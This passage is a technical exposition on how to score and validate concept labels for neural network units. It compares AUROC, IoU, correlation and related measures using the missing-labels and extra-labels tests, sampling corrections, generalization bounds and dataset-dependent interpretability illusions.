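| Label | AUROC | Reversed AUROC | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
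| dog | 0.9995 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| cat | 0.999 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| pet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| animal | 0.75 | 0.998 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

"Pet" has the highest score in every column, but the margins differ greatly. By AUROC, "cat" is almost perfect, although it covers only one of the three images that activate the neuron. Reversed AUROC has the opposite weakness and barely distinguishes "animal" from "pet". With real activations, a little noise could change the order in either of these columns. By IoU and correlation, "pet" scores well above both "cat" and "animal".

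Oikarinen and colleagues argue that most faulty explanations are too broad or too narrow. For example, "dog" is too narrow a label for a polysemantic neuron that responds to dogs and cars, and "bird" is too broad for a neuron that responds only to birds in flight.

### Removing and adding labels

The two tests simulate these errors without requiring knowledge of what the concepts mean. In the missing-labels test, each input that shows the concept loses its label with probability one half. In the extra-labels test, randomly chosen inputs gain the label until about twice as many inputs have it. A measure detects the change if its score falls by more than 0.001, on a scale where the lowest possible score is 0 and the highest is 1. It passes if it detects the change on more than 90% of units.

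Oikarinen and colleagues ran the tests on eight groups of units, including 2,048 hidden neurons of a ResNet-50, the output neurons of two GPT-2 language models, and units trained to recognize bird features such as wing colour. They also simulated ideal neurons that output 1 when the concept is present and 0 otherwise, for concepts found in 0.01% to about 50% of the inputs. The table gives the share of real units on which each measure detected the damage, averaged over the eight groups.

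| Measure | Name in the study | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Recall | precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| F1 | F1-score | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| IoU | IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| AUROC | inverse AUC | 52.8% | 99.99% |
| Reversed AUROC | AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| AUPRC | inverse AUPRC | 99.2% | 95.6% |
| Reversed AUPRC | AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% |
| MAD | MAD | 59.8% | 99.3% |
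| Correlation | correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Cosine | cosine | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| Accuracy | accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |

Correlation, cosine, F1, IoU and reversed AUPRC pass both tests on real and ideal units. AUPRC is borderline, failing only for ideal neurons that fire on about half of all inputs. Doubling such a neuron's concept makes it cover nearly every input, so precision is close to 1 whatever the neuron does. Accuracy, the share of inputs on which the unit and the label agree, fails both tests because most inputs neither activate the unit nor show the concept.

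The measure that CLIP-Dissect uses to choose labels is also borderline. It passed the test on ideal units but detected extra labels on only 59% of real ones. The result depends on λ, the weight of its penalty for words that fit many images, and nobody knows the right value for a hidden neuron in advance.

AUROC's 52.8% is about what chance would produce, so it doesn't mean that AUROC can detect missing labels on half of all neurons. If we remove the label from a random half of the dog pictures, the half that are still labeled will activate the neuron slightly more than the full set on some draws and slightly less on others, and the score will fall about half the time by luck. Most of the results use a single draw per neuron. When Oikarinen and colleagues averaged over 100 draws for a vision transformer's output neurons, AUROC's rate fell from 21% to 14%, while correlation's stayed at 99.9%.

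### Why rare concepts are the problem

Suppose a neuron fires on 10 of 1,000 inputs. We can score it against three labels: one that covers exactly those 10, one that covers only 5 of them, and one that covers all 10 plus 10 others.

| Measure | Exact label | 5 of the 10 | The 10 and 10 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 1.00 | 0.997 | 0.75 |
| MAD | 1.00 | 0.995 | 0.50 |
| IoU | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
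| F1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Correlation | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| AUPRC | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

With the narrow label, 995 inputs don't show the concept and 5 do. Each of those 5 has a higher activation than 990 of the others and ties with the 5 active inputs that the label misses. If ties count half, AUROC is (990 + 2.5) / 995 = 0.997. The 5 missed inputs are half of those the neuron responds to, but they barely lower AUROC because it counts them together with the 990 inputs on which the neuron is inactive, which IoU ignores.

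If an ideal neuron fires on a share γ of the inputs, removing half of the positive labels lowers AUROC by γ / (2(2 − γ)). This is 0.17 when γ is one half and 0.0025 when γ is 1%. The drop is smaller than the 0.001 that the test requires if γ is below 0.4%, as it is for a neuron that detects a single ImageNet class, which covers 0.1% of the validation images.

The real units follow the same pattern. Each bird feature is present in at least 5% of the pictures, and AUROC detected the missing labels on every unit in both bird groups. In the other six groups, it detected them on between 21% and 50% of units. Many SAE features fire on far less than 1% of inputs, so this weakness with rare features matters most for the units researchers now study most.

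Correlation does better than MAD because its formula also includes √(p(1 − p)). Removing half of a rare concept's labels hardly changes MAD, but it multiplies √(p(1 − p)) by about 0.71, so the correlation falls by nearly a third. When a label covers twice as many inputs as it should, the square root grows by a factor of 1.4, but MAD halves, so the correlation falls to about 0.70 of its original value.

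IoU is less dependable than its average suggests. On the output neurons of a place classifier, it detected missing labels on only 57% of units, while correlation detected them on 99%. IoU's activation threshold may explain this. Suppose a class has 100 pictures and the threshold is so high that only 4 of them count as active. IoU is then 4 / 100 = 0.04. If we remove half of the labels, about 2 active pictures and 48 others keep theirs, and IoU barely changes, to 2 / 52, or about 0.038. With a threshold this strict, IoU behaves much like recall. Correlation doesn't need a threshold, and its detection rate was at least 97% in every group on both tests.

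### Neurons whose concept we know

The two tests check only whether a damaged version of the right label scores lower than the original. Oikarinen and colleagues also checked whether right labels score higher than wrong ones, using units whose function we already know, such as the outputs of a classifier. They scored every unit against every candidate label, ranked the pairs by score, and computed the AUPRC of this ranking, with the correct pairs as the positives. A measure gets an AUPRC of 1 if every correct pair scores higher than every incorrect pair.

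Correlation averaged 0.877 over ten setups, followed by cosine at 0.867, reversed AUPRC at 0.841, F1 and IoU at 0.814, and AUROC at 0.757. Precision, which most studies with human raters estimate, averaged only 0.672.

This test is hard for a measure that gives many wrong labels scores close to 1. With 1,000 neurons and 1,000 labels, there are 1,000 correct pairs and 999,000 incorrect ones. If only 0.5% of the incorrect pairs score higher than a typical correct pair, they outnumber the correct pairs five to one. Concept frequency also matters. On a network with units for bird features, AUROC scored 0.896 and correlation 0.888. On GPT-2-small, where each concept was a single token, AUROC scored 0.73 and correlation 0.99.

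The ranking doesn't exactly match the results of the two tests. Recall, which clearly fails the missing-labels test, reached 0.804, while the borderline AUPRC reached only 0.690. One reason is that the evaluation compares scores across neurons as well as across labels. MAD scored 0.999 on 1,000 ImageNet outputs, but fell to 0.187 when Oikarinen and colleagues added 400 units for broader classes such as "dog". This is probably because MAD doesn't adjust for how widely a unit's activations vary. Scores need to be comparable across neurons when a researcher wants to know which of 10,000 neurons have trustworthy labels, but not when choosing the best label for one neuron.

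Output neurons may also differ from hidden neurons in ways that favour some measures, and Oikarinen and colleagues advise against relying too heavily on this comparison.

### Taking half the sample from the top

Labelling a whole dataset by hand is expensive, so researchers often score a neuron's explanation on a small sample. Bills and colleagues took half of their sample from the inputs that activate the neuron most and drew the other half at random. This is called top-and-random sampling, and researchers later adopted it for SAE features.

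Correlation is a much less reliable measure when it is computed only on a mix of highly activating and random inputs. Oikarinen and colleagues took 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 at random. On these samples, correlation could be used to detect extra labels on only 60% of real units, compared with 99.9% on the full data.

We can work out why for an ideal neuron that fires on 1% of inputs. The extra-labels test wrongly labels another 1% of the dataset as examples of the concept. None of these inputs activate the neuron, so they can enter the sample only through the 25 random draws. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or 22%. In the simulation, correlation detected the extra labels 22.6% of the time. In the remaining cases, the sample usually contained no evidence that the label was too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why Huang and colleagues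 found low F1 scores for labels that scored very well under top-and-random sampling.

We can oversample active inputs if we correct for it by multiplying each sampled input's contribution by p/q, where p is its probability under uniform sampling and q is its probability under the scheme we used. Suppose half of the draws come from the 10 most active of 1,000 inputs and half from the whole dataset. Each draw of a top-ten input should then count about 0.02 times, and each draw of any other input 2 times. This correction removes the bias, but we still miss any error that doesn't appear in the sampled inputs.

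In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, an early version of *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) therefore also use the image–text model SigLIP to guess which images show the concept. They sample an image more often if the product of its standardized activation and its standardized SigLIP score is large, whether positive or negative. This favours images that activate the neuron and seem to show the concept, but it also selects images that seem to show the concept and don't activate the neuron. Human raters then supply the labels used to evaluate the explanation. The method needs about 30 times fewer labels than uniform sampling for the same accuracy. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues estimate that checking one explanation of one neuron would cost about $600 without it.

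### What can be said for AUROC

A measure that ignores missing labels has an advantage when labels really are missing, as they are for some of ImageNet's tennis balls. If a neuron detects tennis balls perfectly but half of them are unlabeled, its IoU is 0.50 and its AUROC is about 0.997, the same as for the narrow label above. The vectors a and c are identical in the two cases, so no similarity measure can distinguish a narrow concept from incomplete labels. Whoever chooses the measure has to judge which is more likely.

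Incomplete labels are almost unavoidable in evaluations with generated images. For example, a researcher might generate pictures of tennis balls, compare them with ordinary photographs, and label all the photographs as lacking the concept, although some show tennis balls. Oikarinen and colleagues accept that AUROC and MAD suit this situation, but they recommend combining them with a measure that can detect a label that is too narrow.

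They also say their results fit the common view that AUROC is a poor choice when one class is much rarer than the other. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dispute part of that view in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, showing that AUPRC isn't generally better for rare classes and that the two measures differ in which mistakes they weight most heavily.

Suppose six inputs are ranked from highest to lowest activation, with dogs in second and last place. AUROC is then 3/8 and AUPRC is 0.42. Swapping the second-place dog with the input above it raises AUROC by 1/8 and AUPRC to 0.67. Swapping the last-place dog with the input above it instead also raises AUROC by 1/8, but raises AUPRC only to 0.45. AUROC gives every such correction equal weight, while AUPRC gives more weight to corrections near the top, and neither weighting is right for all purposes.

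AUROC's failure on the missing-labels test still matters despite this argument, because McDermott and colleagues compare different models on the same labels, so the concept frequency is fixed. When we label a neuron, we compare different labels for the same model, and labels such as "cat" and "pet" have different frequencies. But their result is a reason not to replace AUROC with AUPRC simply because concepts are rare. AUPRC also did worse than AUROC on the neurons with known concepts.

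The best argument for AUROC is that correlation measures something different. Suppose a neuron's activations on 50,000 images follow a bell curve, and the 50 highest are for the 50 pictures of pangolins. Its AUROC is 1.00, but its correlation with "pangolin" is only about 0.11. Although activations on the pangolin pictures average 3.4 standard deviations above the mean, those pictures make up only 0.1% of the images. Squaring the correlation shows that the label accounts for about 1% of the variation in the neuron's activations.

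The AUROC and the correlation are both correct. The neuron's activation separates pangolin images perfectly from the rest, but the label "pangolin" explains almost none of the variation in activation among ordinary images. The AUROC therefore supports the claim that the neuron contains a usable signal for pangolins, while the correlation is a reason to doubt that the label describes what the neuron responds to in general. IoU could support either conclusion, since it is 1.00 if the top 0.1% of images count as active and 0.02 if the top 5% do.

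In recent results, different measures gave the same labels very different scores. In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) used a language model to propose labels for a neuron and an image generator to illustrate them, so that the neuron's responses could guide the next proposal. They steered the search by the neuron's average activation on the generated images rather than by AUROC, because AUROC "frequently saturates". Across six combinations of model and training data, the final labels had an average AUROC of 0.95 but an average correlation of only about 0.05.

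The choice of measure also changes which method looks best. For a ResNet-50 trained on places, LINE's labels scored higher than those of an older method, Describe-and-Dissect, on AUROC (0.94 against 0.84) but lower on correlation (0.036 against 0.057). This isn't a clean comparison of the measures, because the AUROC used generated pictures and the correlation used SigLIP's scores for real ones. Zaigrajew and colleagues suggest that tuning the search towards the measures Oikarinen and colleagues recommend might give better labels.

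Researchers haven't settled on one measure. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matches each annotated attribute with the SAE feature that has the highest F1. Pomerants and colleagues still use AUROC for their protein models. AUROC is easier to defend for amino acids than for ImageNet classes, since each of the 20 amino acids makes up 5% of a protein on average. AUROC saturates for much rarer concepts, which fits with their stricter requirement for special tokens.

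Oikarinen and colleagues improved on AUROC by taking the harmonic mean of AUROC and reversed AUROC, by analogy with F1. This measure passed both tests on ideal neurons. On a vision transformer's outputs, including units for broader classes, it scored 0.90 at separating right labels from wrong ones, compared with 0.81 for AUROC alone and 0.94 for correlation. Correlation is the better default for choosing among labels of different breadth, and reports of AUROC should include the concept frequency.

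### How much the two tests prove

Someone who gives a dog neuron too narrow a label will probably call it "husky" rather than choose a random half of the dog pictures. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the tests on a vision transformer with real subclasses and superclasses from WordNet. AUROC detected labels that were too narrow on 54% of units with real subclasses and 52% with random subsets, while correlation detected them on 100% in both cases. Some other rates changed more. Reversed AUROC detected labels that were too broad on 52% of units with real superclasses but only 17% with random ones. None of the changes reversed a clear pass or failure.

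The minimum drop of 0.001 is arbitrary, and AUROC's result depends on it. On the same model's outputs, AUROC detected missing labels on 78% of units when the required drop was 0.0001, and on 4% when it was 0.01. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore give a stricter definition for ideal neurons, which requires a measure's score to drop by at least some fixed amount however rare the concept is. IoU passes because it always falls by 0.5, but AUROC fails for any fixed minimum because its drop shrinks towards zero as the concept becomes rarer.

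Nobody knows the right labels for the hidden neurons, so the tests started from the label with the highest IoU. That choice may have helped IoU a little, but it can't explain the results for output neurons or ideal neurons.

A good measure must pass both tests, but passing them isn't enough. Cosine similarity passes both, yet on the eight pictures it gives "dog" 0.77 and the label "picture", which covers all eight, 0.81. If we add 1 to every activation, "dog" falls to 0.70 and "picture" rises to 0.98. The addition doesn't change what the neuron distinguishes, and the next layer could cancel it by adjusting a constant. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to the activations of the bird units, cosine's score for separating right labels from wrong ones fell from 0.90 to 0.04. No other measure's score changed.

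### Saliency and selectivity

All these measures compare a unit with one concept at a time, but a neuron that matches "dog" well could match "sheep" and "grass" almost as well. Knauer and Rodner's *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) looks for neurons that respond to a single concept, which neuroscientists call grandmother cells. It defines two scores based on the mutual information between a neuron's activations and a concept's labels.

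A neuron's saliency for a concept is −log r, where r is the share of all neurons that carry at least as much information about the concept as this one does. Its selectivity for the concept is this saliency divided by the sum of its saliencies for all the concepts on the list.

Knauer and Rodner applied the scores to TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables. Their data were records of emergency department visits, and their concepts were diagnostic codes. For each of four prediction tasks, they picked the most salient and selective neuron-concept pair. Two of the four pairs were statistically significant. Even the best, a neuron for congenital malformations, had a selectivity of only 0.73, so they found no grandmother cells in the strict sense.

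Ranking can make a weak match look strong, because the neuron with the most information about a concept always gets the highest possible saliency (log 2,304, or 7.74, in this network), even if it carries hardly any information. A follow-up, *ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026), replaces the rank with the mutual information itself, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. It also estimates chance levels by shuffling diagnosis codes among patients, keeping each patient's codes together to preserve the relationships between codes. In a newer version of TabPFN, fewer than 1% of neurons were significantly salient and selective for a concept.

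The new saliency should be lower both for labels that are too narrow and for labels that are too broad. If we rescale it by the average of the two entropies, then for the neuron that fires on 10 of 1,000 inputs it falls from 1.00 with the correct label to 0.56 with the narrow one and 0.55 with the broad one. It also detects relationships that AUROC and correlation can miss, such as the one between dogs and the neuron that outputs 2 for dogs and 0 or 4 for everything else.

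Selectivity depends heavily on the list of concepts. Suppose a neuron has a saliency of 0.3 for "dog" and 0.1 each for "sheep" and "grass". Its selectivity for "dog" is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.60. If we add "husky", "mammal" and "animal" to the list, each with a saliency of 0.2, the selectivity falls to 0.3 / 1.1 = 0.27, although the neuron hasn't changed and the new concepts overlap with "dog". Knauer and colleagues saw this effect in their results, where the 24 broadest diagnostic codes had higher selectivity than the hundreds of narrower ones. A selectivity score is therefore meaningful only alongside its list, and we can't compare scores from different lists.

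## How the choice and number of test inputs change the answer

A score also depends on which inputs we test. In the table of 1,000 photographs, the unit fired on 30 of the 100 dogs, so its recall was 0.30. If it fires on 30% of all dog photographs, another 100 dogs could easily give 25 or 35. The recall in the table is an estimate of the unit's recall on all the photographs we might have tested. The same is true of AUROC, IoU and correlation. A larger dataset of the same kind gives a more accurate estimate, but if every dog in it is on a lawn, we still won't know how often the unit fires on dogs elsewhere.

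### Labelling as learning in reverse

Yan and colleagues write sim(f, c) for the true score of a unit f and a concept c, and ŝim(f, c) for the estimate from a probing dataset. They treat labelling as machine learning in reverse because learning theory already deals with this kind of gap between an estimate and the true value. A network usually does better on its training examples than on new ones, partly because training selected it for its results on those examples. The more networks there are to choose from, the more luck can affect the choice. In labelling, the candidate concepts take the place of the candidate networks, so the highest of 1,473 scores is probably partly due to chance.

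Let r(δ) be an error term such that, for one concept chosen in advance, the estimate is off by more than r(δ) with probability at most δ. The main theorem covers a finite set C of |C| candidate concepts. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|ŝim(f, c) − sim(f, c)| ≤ r(δ / |C|) for every c in C

The proof has four steps:

1. Allow each concept a failure probability of δ / |C|. Its estimate is then off by more than r(δ / |C|) with at most that probability.
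2. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. This is the union bound, and it holds even when concepts overlap, as "dog" and "husky" do.
3. Adding up |C| probabilities of δ / |C| gives δ.
4. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the estimates are therefore within r(δ / |C|) of the truth. This includes the estimate for the winner, although we chose it after seeing the scores.

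A corollary compares the chosen concept ĉ with the truly best candidate c*:

sim(f, ĉ) ≥ sim(f, c*) − 2r(δ / |C|)

The true score of ĉ is at most r below its estimate. That estimate is at least as high as the estimate for c*, since otherwise we would have chosen c*. The estimate for c* is at most r below its true score. The true score of ĉ is therefore at most 2r below that of c*. The corollary shows that the concept we chose scores nearly as well as the best one, though it may not be the best.

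The theorem assumes that the inputs are independent random draws from the distribution the claim is about. Yan and colleagues also require a measure with values between 0 and 1.

### The size of the error

Here n is the number of inputs in the dataset and ρ is the concept frequency.

| Measure | Error term r(δ) | Meaning of m |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)) | |
| AUROC | √(ln(2/δ) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)n)) | |
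| IoU | √(ln(2/δ) / (2m)) | inputs that activate the unit, show the concept, or both |
| Precision | √(ln(2/δ) / (2m)) | inputs that activate the unit |
| Recall | √(ln(2/δ) / (2m)) | inputs that show the concept |

In the last three rows, m has to be a count. Yan and colleagues define it as a fraction of the dataset in the notation for their formulas, but their derivation uses a count. If m were a fraction, the error would not shrink as the dataset grew.

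The AUROC term comes from *A Large Deviation Bound for the Area Under the ROC Curve*, by Agarwal, Graepel and colleagues. AUROC is harder to analyse than accuracy because each input appears in many pairs, so the pairs aren't independent. The proof uses a limit on how much replacing one input can change the AUROC. With 50 pictures of pangolins and 49,950 other pictures, that limit is 1/50 for a pangolin picture and 1/49,950 for any other. Almost all of the error therefore comes from the rare pangolin pictures. Even when half of the inputs show the concept, the AUROC bound requires four times as many inputs as the accuracy bound.

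Agarwal and colleagues also applied the union bound to a finite set of ranking functions, all scored against the same labels. Yan and colleagues used the same argument but kept the function fixed and varied the labels.

We can work out the AUROC bound for the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and the 1,473 concepts that Bykov and colleagues use as candidates. At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, so the logarithm is ln(2 × 1,473 / 0.05), or 10.98.

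| Concept frequency | Images with the concept | Error for one label chosen in advance | Error for all 1,473 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| 1% | 500 | 0.061 | 0.105 |
| 10% | 5,000 | 0.020 | 0.035 |

For a single ImageNet class, which covers 0.1% of the images, the guarantee is very weak. An observed AUROC of 0.80 is compatible with a true value of 0.47, which is below chance. If both the chosen concept and the best one are this rare, the corollary implies only that the chosen concept's AUROC could be as much as 0.66 below the best. If both appear in 10% of the images, the gap is at most 0.07.

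The number of candidates matters much less than the number of relevant images, because the number of candidates appears only inside a logarithm. Replacing the 1,473 concepts with a list of 20,000 words raises the error for the rare concept from 0.33 to 0.37. To reduce the error to 0.05 with the original list, we would need about 2.2 million images.

These bounds are cautious because they hold for any unit and any distribution of activations. If a neuron almost always ranks images of the concept above other images, its AUROC varies much less between samples. For a true value of 0.99 and 50 images that show the concept, the standard deviation is at most about 0.014. This may be why Yan and colleagues found that AUROC did much better on the output neurons of a ResNet-50 than on their synthetic data. They similarly suggest that these neurons are especially good at separating their own classes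 from the rest. A neuron in the middle of a network with an AUROC of 0.70 separates the concept less well, so its AUROC can vary more between samples.

### Correcting for many candidates

The Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether an AUROC differs from chance, also needs an adjustment when we choose the best of many labels and test it. Bykov and colleagues apply the usual 5% level to the best label. But if a neuron is unrelated to all 1,473 concepts, about 74 of them will still pass a two-sided test at that level on average, about half of them with an AUROC above 0.5. The best of the 1,000 ImageNet classes alone would typically reach an AUROC of about 0.63 by chance.

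The Bonferroni correction, which follows from the union bound, divides 5% by 1,473 and so requires a p-value below 0.0034%. For a normal distribution, the result must be 4.15 standard deviations from chance instead of 1.96. The standard deviation for a class with 50 images is 0.041, so the AUROC needed for significance rises from about 0.58 to about 0.67. For "dog", with 5,900 images, it rises only from 0.508 to 0.517.

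This correction is somewhat too strict when concepts overlap. A more exact method is to shuffle the neuron's activations among the images many times, score all 1,473 concepts each time, and record the highest AUROC. A label passes if its AUROC is higher than 95% of these maxima. Pomerants and colleagues did something similar with random sets of tokens for their protein models.

INVERT's AUROC of 0.99 for neuron 154 and the label "Chinese text" is far above either threshold. An AUROC of 0.62 for a label with 50 images is not far above either, although it would be significant in an uncorrected test.

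### Common and rare concepts in simulation

To see how fast the estimates improve in practice, Yan and colleagues simulated a unit that is active on 5% of inputs, which let them compare the estimates with known true scores. They drew 1,000 random datasets of each size and recorded the 95th percentile of the error.

The first concept was common, appearing in 5% of inputs, and the unit fired on 60% of those. Accuracy had the smallest error, followed by AUROC, then IoU, precision and recall, which had about the same error. The second concept appeared in only 0.1% of inputs, and the unit fired on 90% of those. Accuracy still had the smallest error, but AUROC and recall now had much larger errors than precision and IoU.

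Yan and colleagues suggest switching to another measure when AUROC's error is large, but we can estimate accuracy very precisely for the rare concept and still not know whether the label is any good. The label's true accuracy is 0.951, and a label that applies to no input would have an accuracy of 0.950, because the unit is inactive on 95% of inputs.

Another reason the precision estimate varies less than the recall estimate is that precision itself is much smaller here. For the rare concept, the true precision is 0.018, since most of the inputs that activate the unit show something else, while the true recall is 0.90. With 10,000 inputs, the standard deviation of the estimate is about 0.006 for precision, a third of the true value, and 0.095 for recall, about a tenth of the true value. A fair comparison would measure how often each metric ranks the right label above the other candidate labels.

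In a second simulation, which comes closer to this, Yan and colleagues gave each unit 1,000 candidate concepts with frequencies between 0.01% and 10%. They recorded how far the chosen concept's true score fell below the best candidate's. For every measure, this gap shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as the theorem predicts, so halving it takes about four times as many inputs.

Yan and colleagues also ran CLIP-Dissect on ResNet-50 neurons with 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 real images. The labels for one neuron included "merchandising", "slogan" and "signage", and those for another included "sculpture", "reptiles" and "python". They judge that the labels became more accurate with more images, but this is their interpretation of a few examples.

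### Bootstrap sets of concepts

We can give a neuron a short list of concepts that probably includes the right one, instead of a single label. Yan and colleagues do this with the bootstrap, a standard way to estimate how much a result depends on the sample. From a dataset of n inputs, they draw n inputs at random with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. They repeat this K times, run the labelling method on each resampled dataset, and count how often it picks each concept. They then add concepts to the list, starting with the most frequent, until the list accounts for at least 95% of the runs.

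Their guarantee that the list contains the right concept has three conditions:

- The right concept is among the candidates.
- Its true score is higher than every rival's by at least some margin Δ.
- The runs are independent, and each finds the right concept with probability at least 1 − p, where p is the value for which r(p / |C|) = Δ/2.

The paper gives two inconsistent formulas for the probability that the list contains the right concept, but we can calculate a lower bound directly. The right concept is certain to be on the list if it wins at least 6 of the 100 runs. Even if each run had only a 10% chance of picking it, it would win at least 6 of 100 independent runs with a probability of 94%, so the list would contain it with at least that probability.

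The guarantee is this strong only if the runs are independent, and resamples of one dataset aren't independent in the required sense because they all share the original's peculiarities. Suppose a neuron truly matches "husky" better than "malamute", but the dataset's 50 husky pictures include several odd ones, and "malamute" wins 97 of 100 resamples. The list will then contain only "malamute", and drawing 10,000 resamples instead of 100 wouldn't help. The theorem would apply to 100 separately collected datasets. We could also split the 50,000 ImageNet images into 100 separate parts, but each part would contain only half a husky picture on average.

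The margin condition is also hard to meet. With AUROC, 50,000 images and 1,473 candidate concepts that each appear in 0.1% of the images, p falls below 1 only if the right concept scores more than 0.57 above every other candidate. If each concept appears in 10% of the images, the margin must exceed 0.06. The scores of closely related classes, such as two breeds of dog, will often differ by much less than this.

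The bootstrap is still a useful check for sampling noise. If a neuron's label changes from one resample to the next, the dataset doesn't contain enough evidence to choose between the candidate labels. The check takes little extra compute because the network processes each image only once. For CLIP-Dissect on ConvNeXt-Base, a newer convolutional network, 100 resamples added about 30% to the running time.

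Yan and colleagues applied the method to three image classifiers.

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection: runs won by the top label | 79.2% | 91.3% | 27.8% |
| CLIP-Dissect: runs won by the top label | 66.9% | 51.2% | 53.7% |
| Network Dissection: labels needed to cover 90% of runs | 2.08 | 1.34 | 6.99 |
| CLIP-Dissect: labels needed to cover 90% of runs | 3.11 | 5.93 | 5.61 |

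On ResNet-50, Network Dissection was more stable and gave more concrete labels. CLIP-Dissect's labels were more varied and sometimes abstract, such as "fostering" and "bibliographic", but it found some concepts that Network Dissection missed, such as "birding" for neuron 89. Yan and colleagues suggest that Network Dissection is more stable because it uses the location of each concept in the image. This can't be the whole explanation, because Network Dissection uses the same information on ConvNeXt-Base, where it was less stable than CLIP-Dissect.

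Stability also doesn't show that a label is right, since a method that labeled every neuron "dog" would give the same answer in all 100 runs.

### One neuron in several collections of text

The theorem and the bootstrap both assume that the probing dataset is a random sample of the inputs we care about. When it isn't, the explanation can depend on which dataset was used. Bolukbasi and colleagues found a different theme among the top sentences of each collection for neuron 221 in BERT. Using ten times as many Quora questions would probably have made the explanation "questions about the meaning of songs" look more convincing, because the new questions would have come from the same website.

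Bolukbasi and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. They attribute it partly to common text datasets, each of which covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences, and partly to the geometry of BERT's activations. Sentences with similar meanings tend to have similar activations, so the sentences furthest along any direction are often close to each other and share a theme, even if the direction has nothing to do with that theme.

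The same thing happens on a map. The ten easternmost towns in mainland France are all in Alsace, and the ten easternmost towns in Japan are all in Hokkaido. Each list has an obvious theme, but "east" means neither Alsace nor Hokkaido. Different collections of text likewise occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, so the texts furthest along the same direction have different themes in each collection. This also explains why the annotators found patterns in most of the top-activating sets for random directions. A third cause, according to Bolukbasi and colleagues, is that annotators sometimes see patterns that aren't there.

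Only a few of the directions they studied had a pattern that held in all the datasets. They distinguish these global concepts from concepts that hold only in one region of the activation space or only within one dataset. They recommend testing every hypothesis on several datasets.

### The same problem with images

Scoring all the inputs instead of the top ten doesn't remove the problem. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran Network Dissection twice on a ResNet18 trained to recognize places, once with 19,733 images from the ADE20k collection and once with 10,103 from Pascal. Both collections are parts of Broden. They compared the labels of 123 neurons that passed the method's IoU threshold of 0.04 in both runs.

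| Neuron | Label from ADE20k | Label from Pascal | IoU on ADE20k | IoU on Pascal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant | potted plant | 0.082 | 0.194 |
| 257 | tent | bus | 0.042 | 0.279 |
| 446 | pool table | TV | 0.193 | 0.086 |
| 239 | pool table | horse | 0.069 | 0.171 |

About half of the 123 neurons got very different labels when the dataset changed (60 according to the paper's main text, 69 according to its appendix).

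These neurons may be polysemantic, with each dataset revealing one of their concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues reject this explanation because only 7 of the 69 neurons had an IoU above 0.04 for both labels. But a low IoU doesn't rule it out, because IoU also depends on how common a concept is. Suppose horses cover 0.01% of the pixels in ADE20k. A channel that marks 0.5% of the pixels can't have an IoU above 0.02 for "horse", even if it marks every horse. Frequency is a real concern here because dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of the ADE20k images.

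Pascal pictures of bedrooms also tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k pictures show whole rooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained linear classifiers on each dataset to find directions for 32 concepts. The classifiers worked well on both datasets, with average AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.88, but the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, so they were almost at right angles.

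Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probing dataset that resembles the network's training data. To measure this, they retrained only the network's last layer to reproduce its original predictions on the probing images. The retrained network matched the original predictions for 75.7% of the ADE20k images and 63.7% of the Pascal images, so neither dataset closely resembles the training data.

Their advice suits a claim about how a neuron behaves in ordinary use, but following it can leave a wrong label undetected. In the chest X-ray example, this would happen if the probing dataset had the same hospital markings as the training data. So we also need some inputs that are deliberately unlike the training data, such as the 100 images with printed text that changed neuron 154's label.

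The inputs without the concept matter just as much. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) discusses this for the concept "politician". Suppose a neuron fires on every person's name. If 1% of the inputs without politicians contain other names, the neuron has an AUROC of 0.995 for "politician". If all of them do, its AUROC is 0.5, and only this second test reveals that the label is too narrow.

### What later researchers made of the illusion

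Some researchers think they can avoid the problem found in BERT by choosing neurons and data carefully. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons that promote a specific next word, and argues that these should behave more consistently than the neurons in BERT. Its prompts come from the Pile, a mixture of many text collections, and each neuron's top prompts come from at least two of those collections. Using two collections is better than using one, but both can still share a theme, and the top prompts don't show what the neuron does at lower activations. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could return if a neuron reached its highest activations only in one kind of text, and leaves lower activations to future work.

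Others see the result as part of a wider statistical problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) groups it with the findings of Ramaswamy and colleagues and a study in which SAEs found apparently interpretable features in language models with random, untrained weights. The title refers to a brain scan of a dead salmon that seemed to show activity until the researchers corrected for the thousands of places they had tested. Joshi and colleagues cite the same experiment and note that automatic scores for explanations can be high even on random structure.

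*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes comparing results with those from randomized networks. This would expose a method that finds convincing labels even in those networks. It might not have exposed the mistake about neuron 221, because a trained neuron could easily match "questions about songs" better than any random one and still respond to something else in other text.

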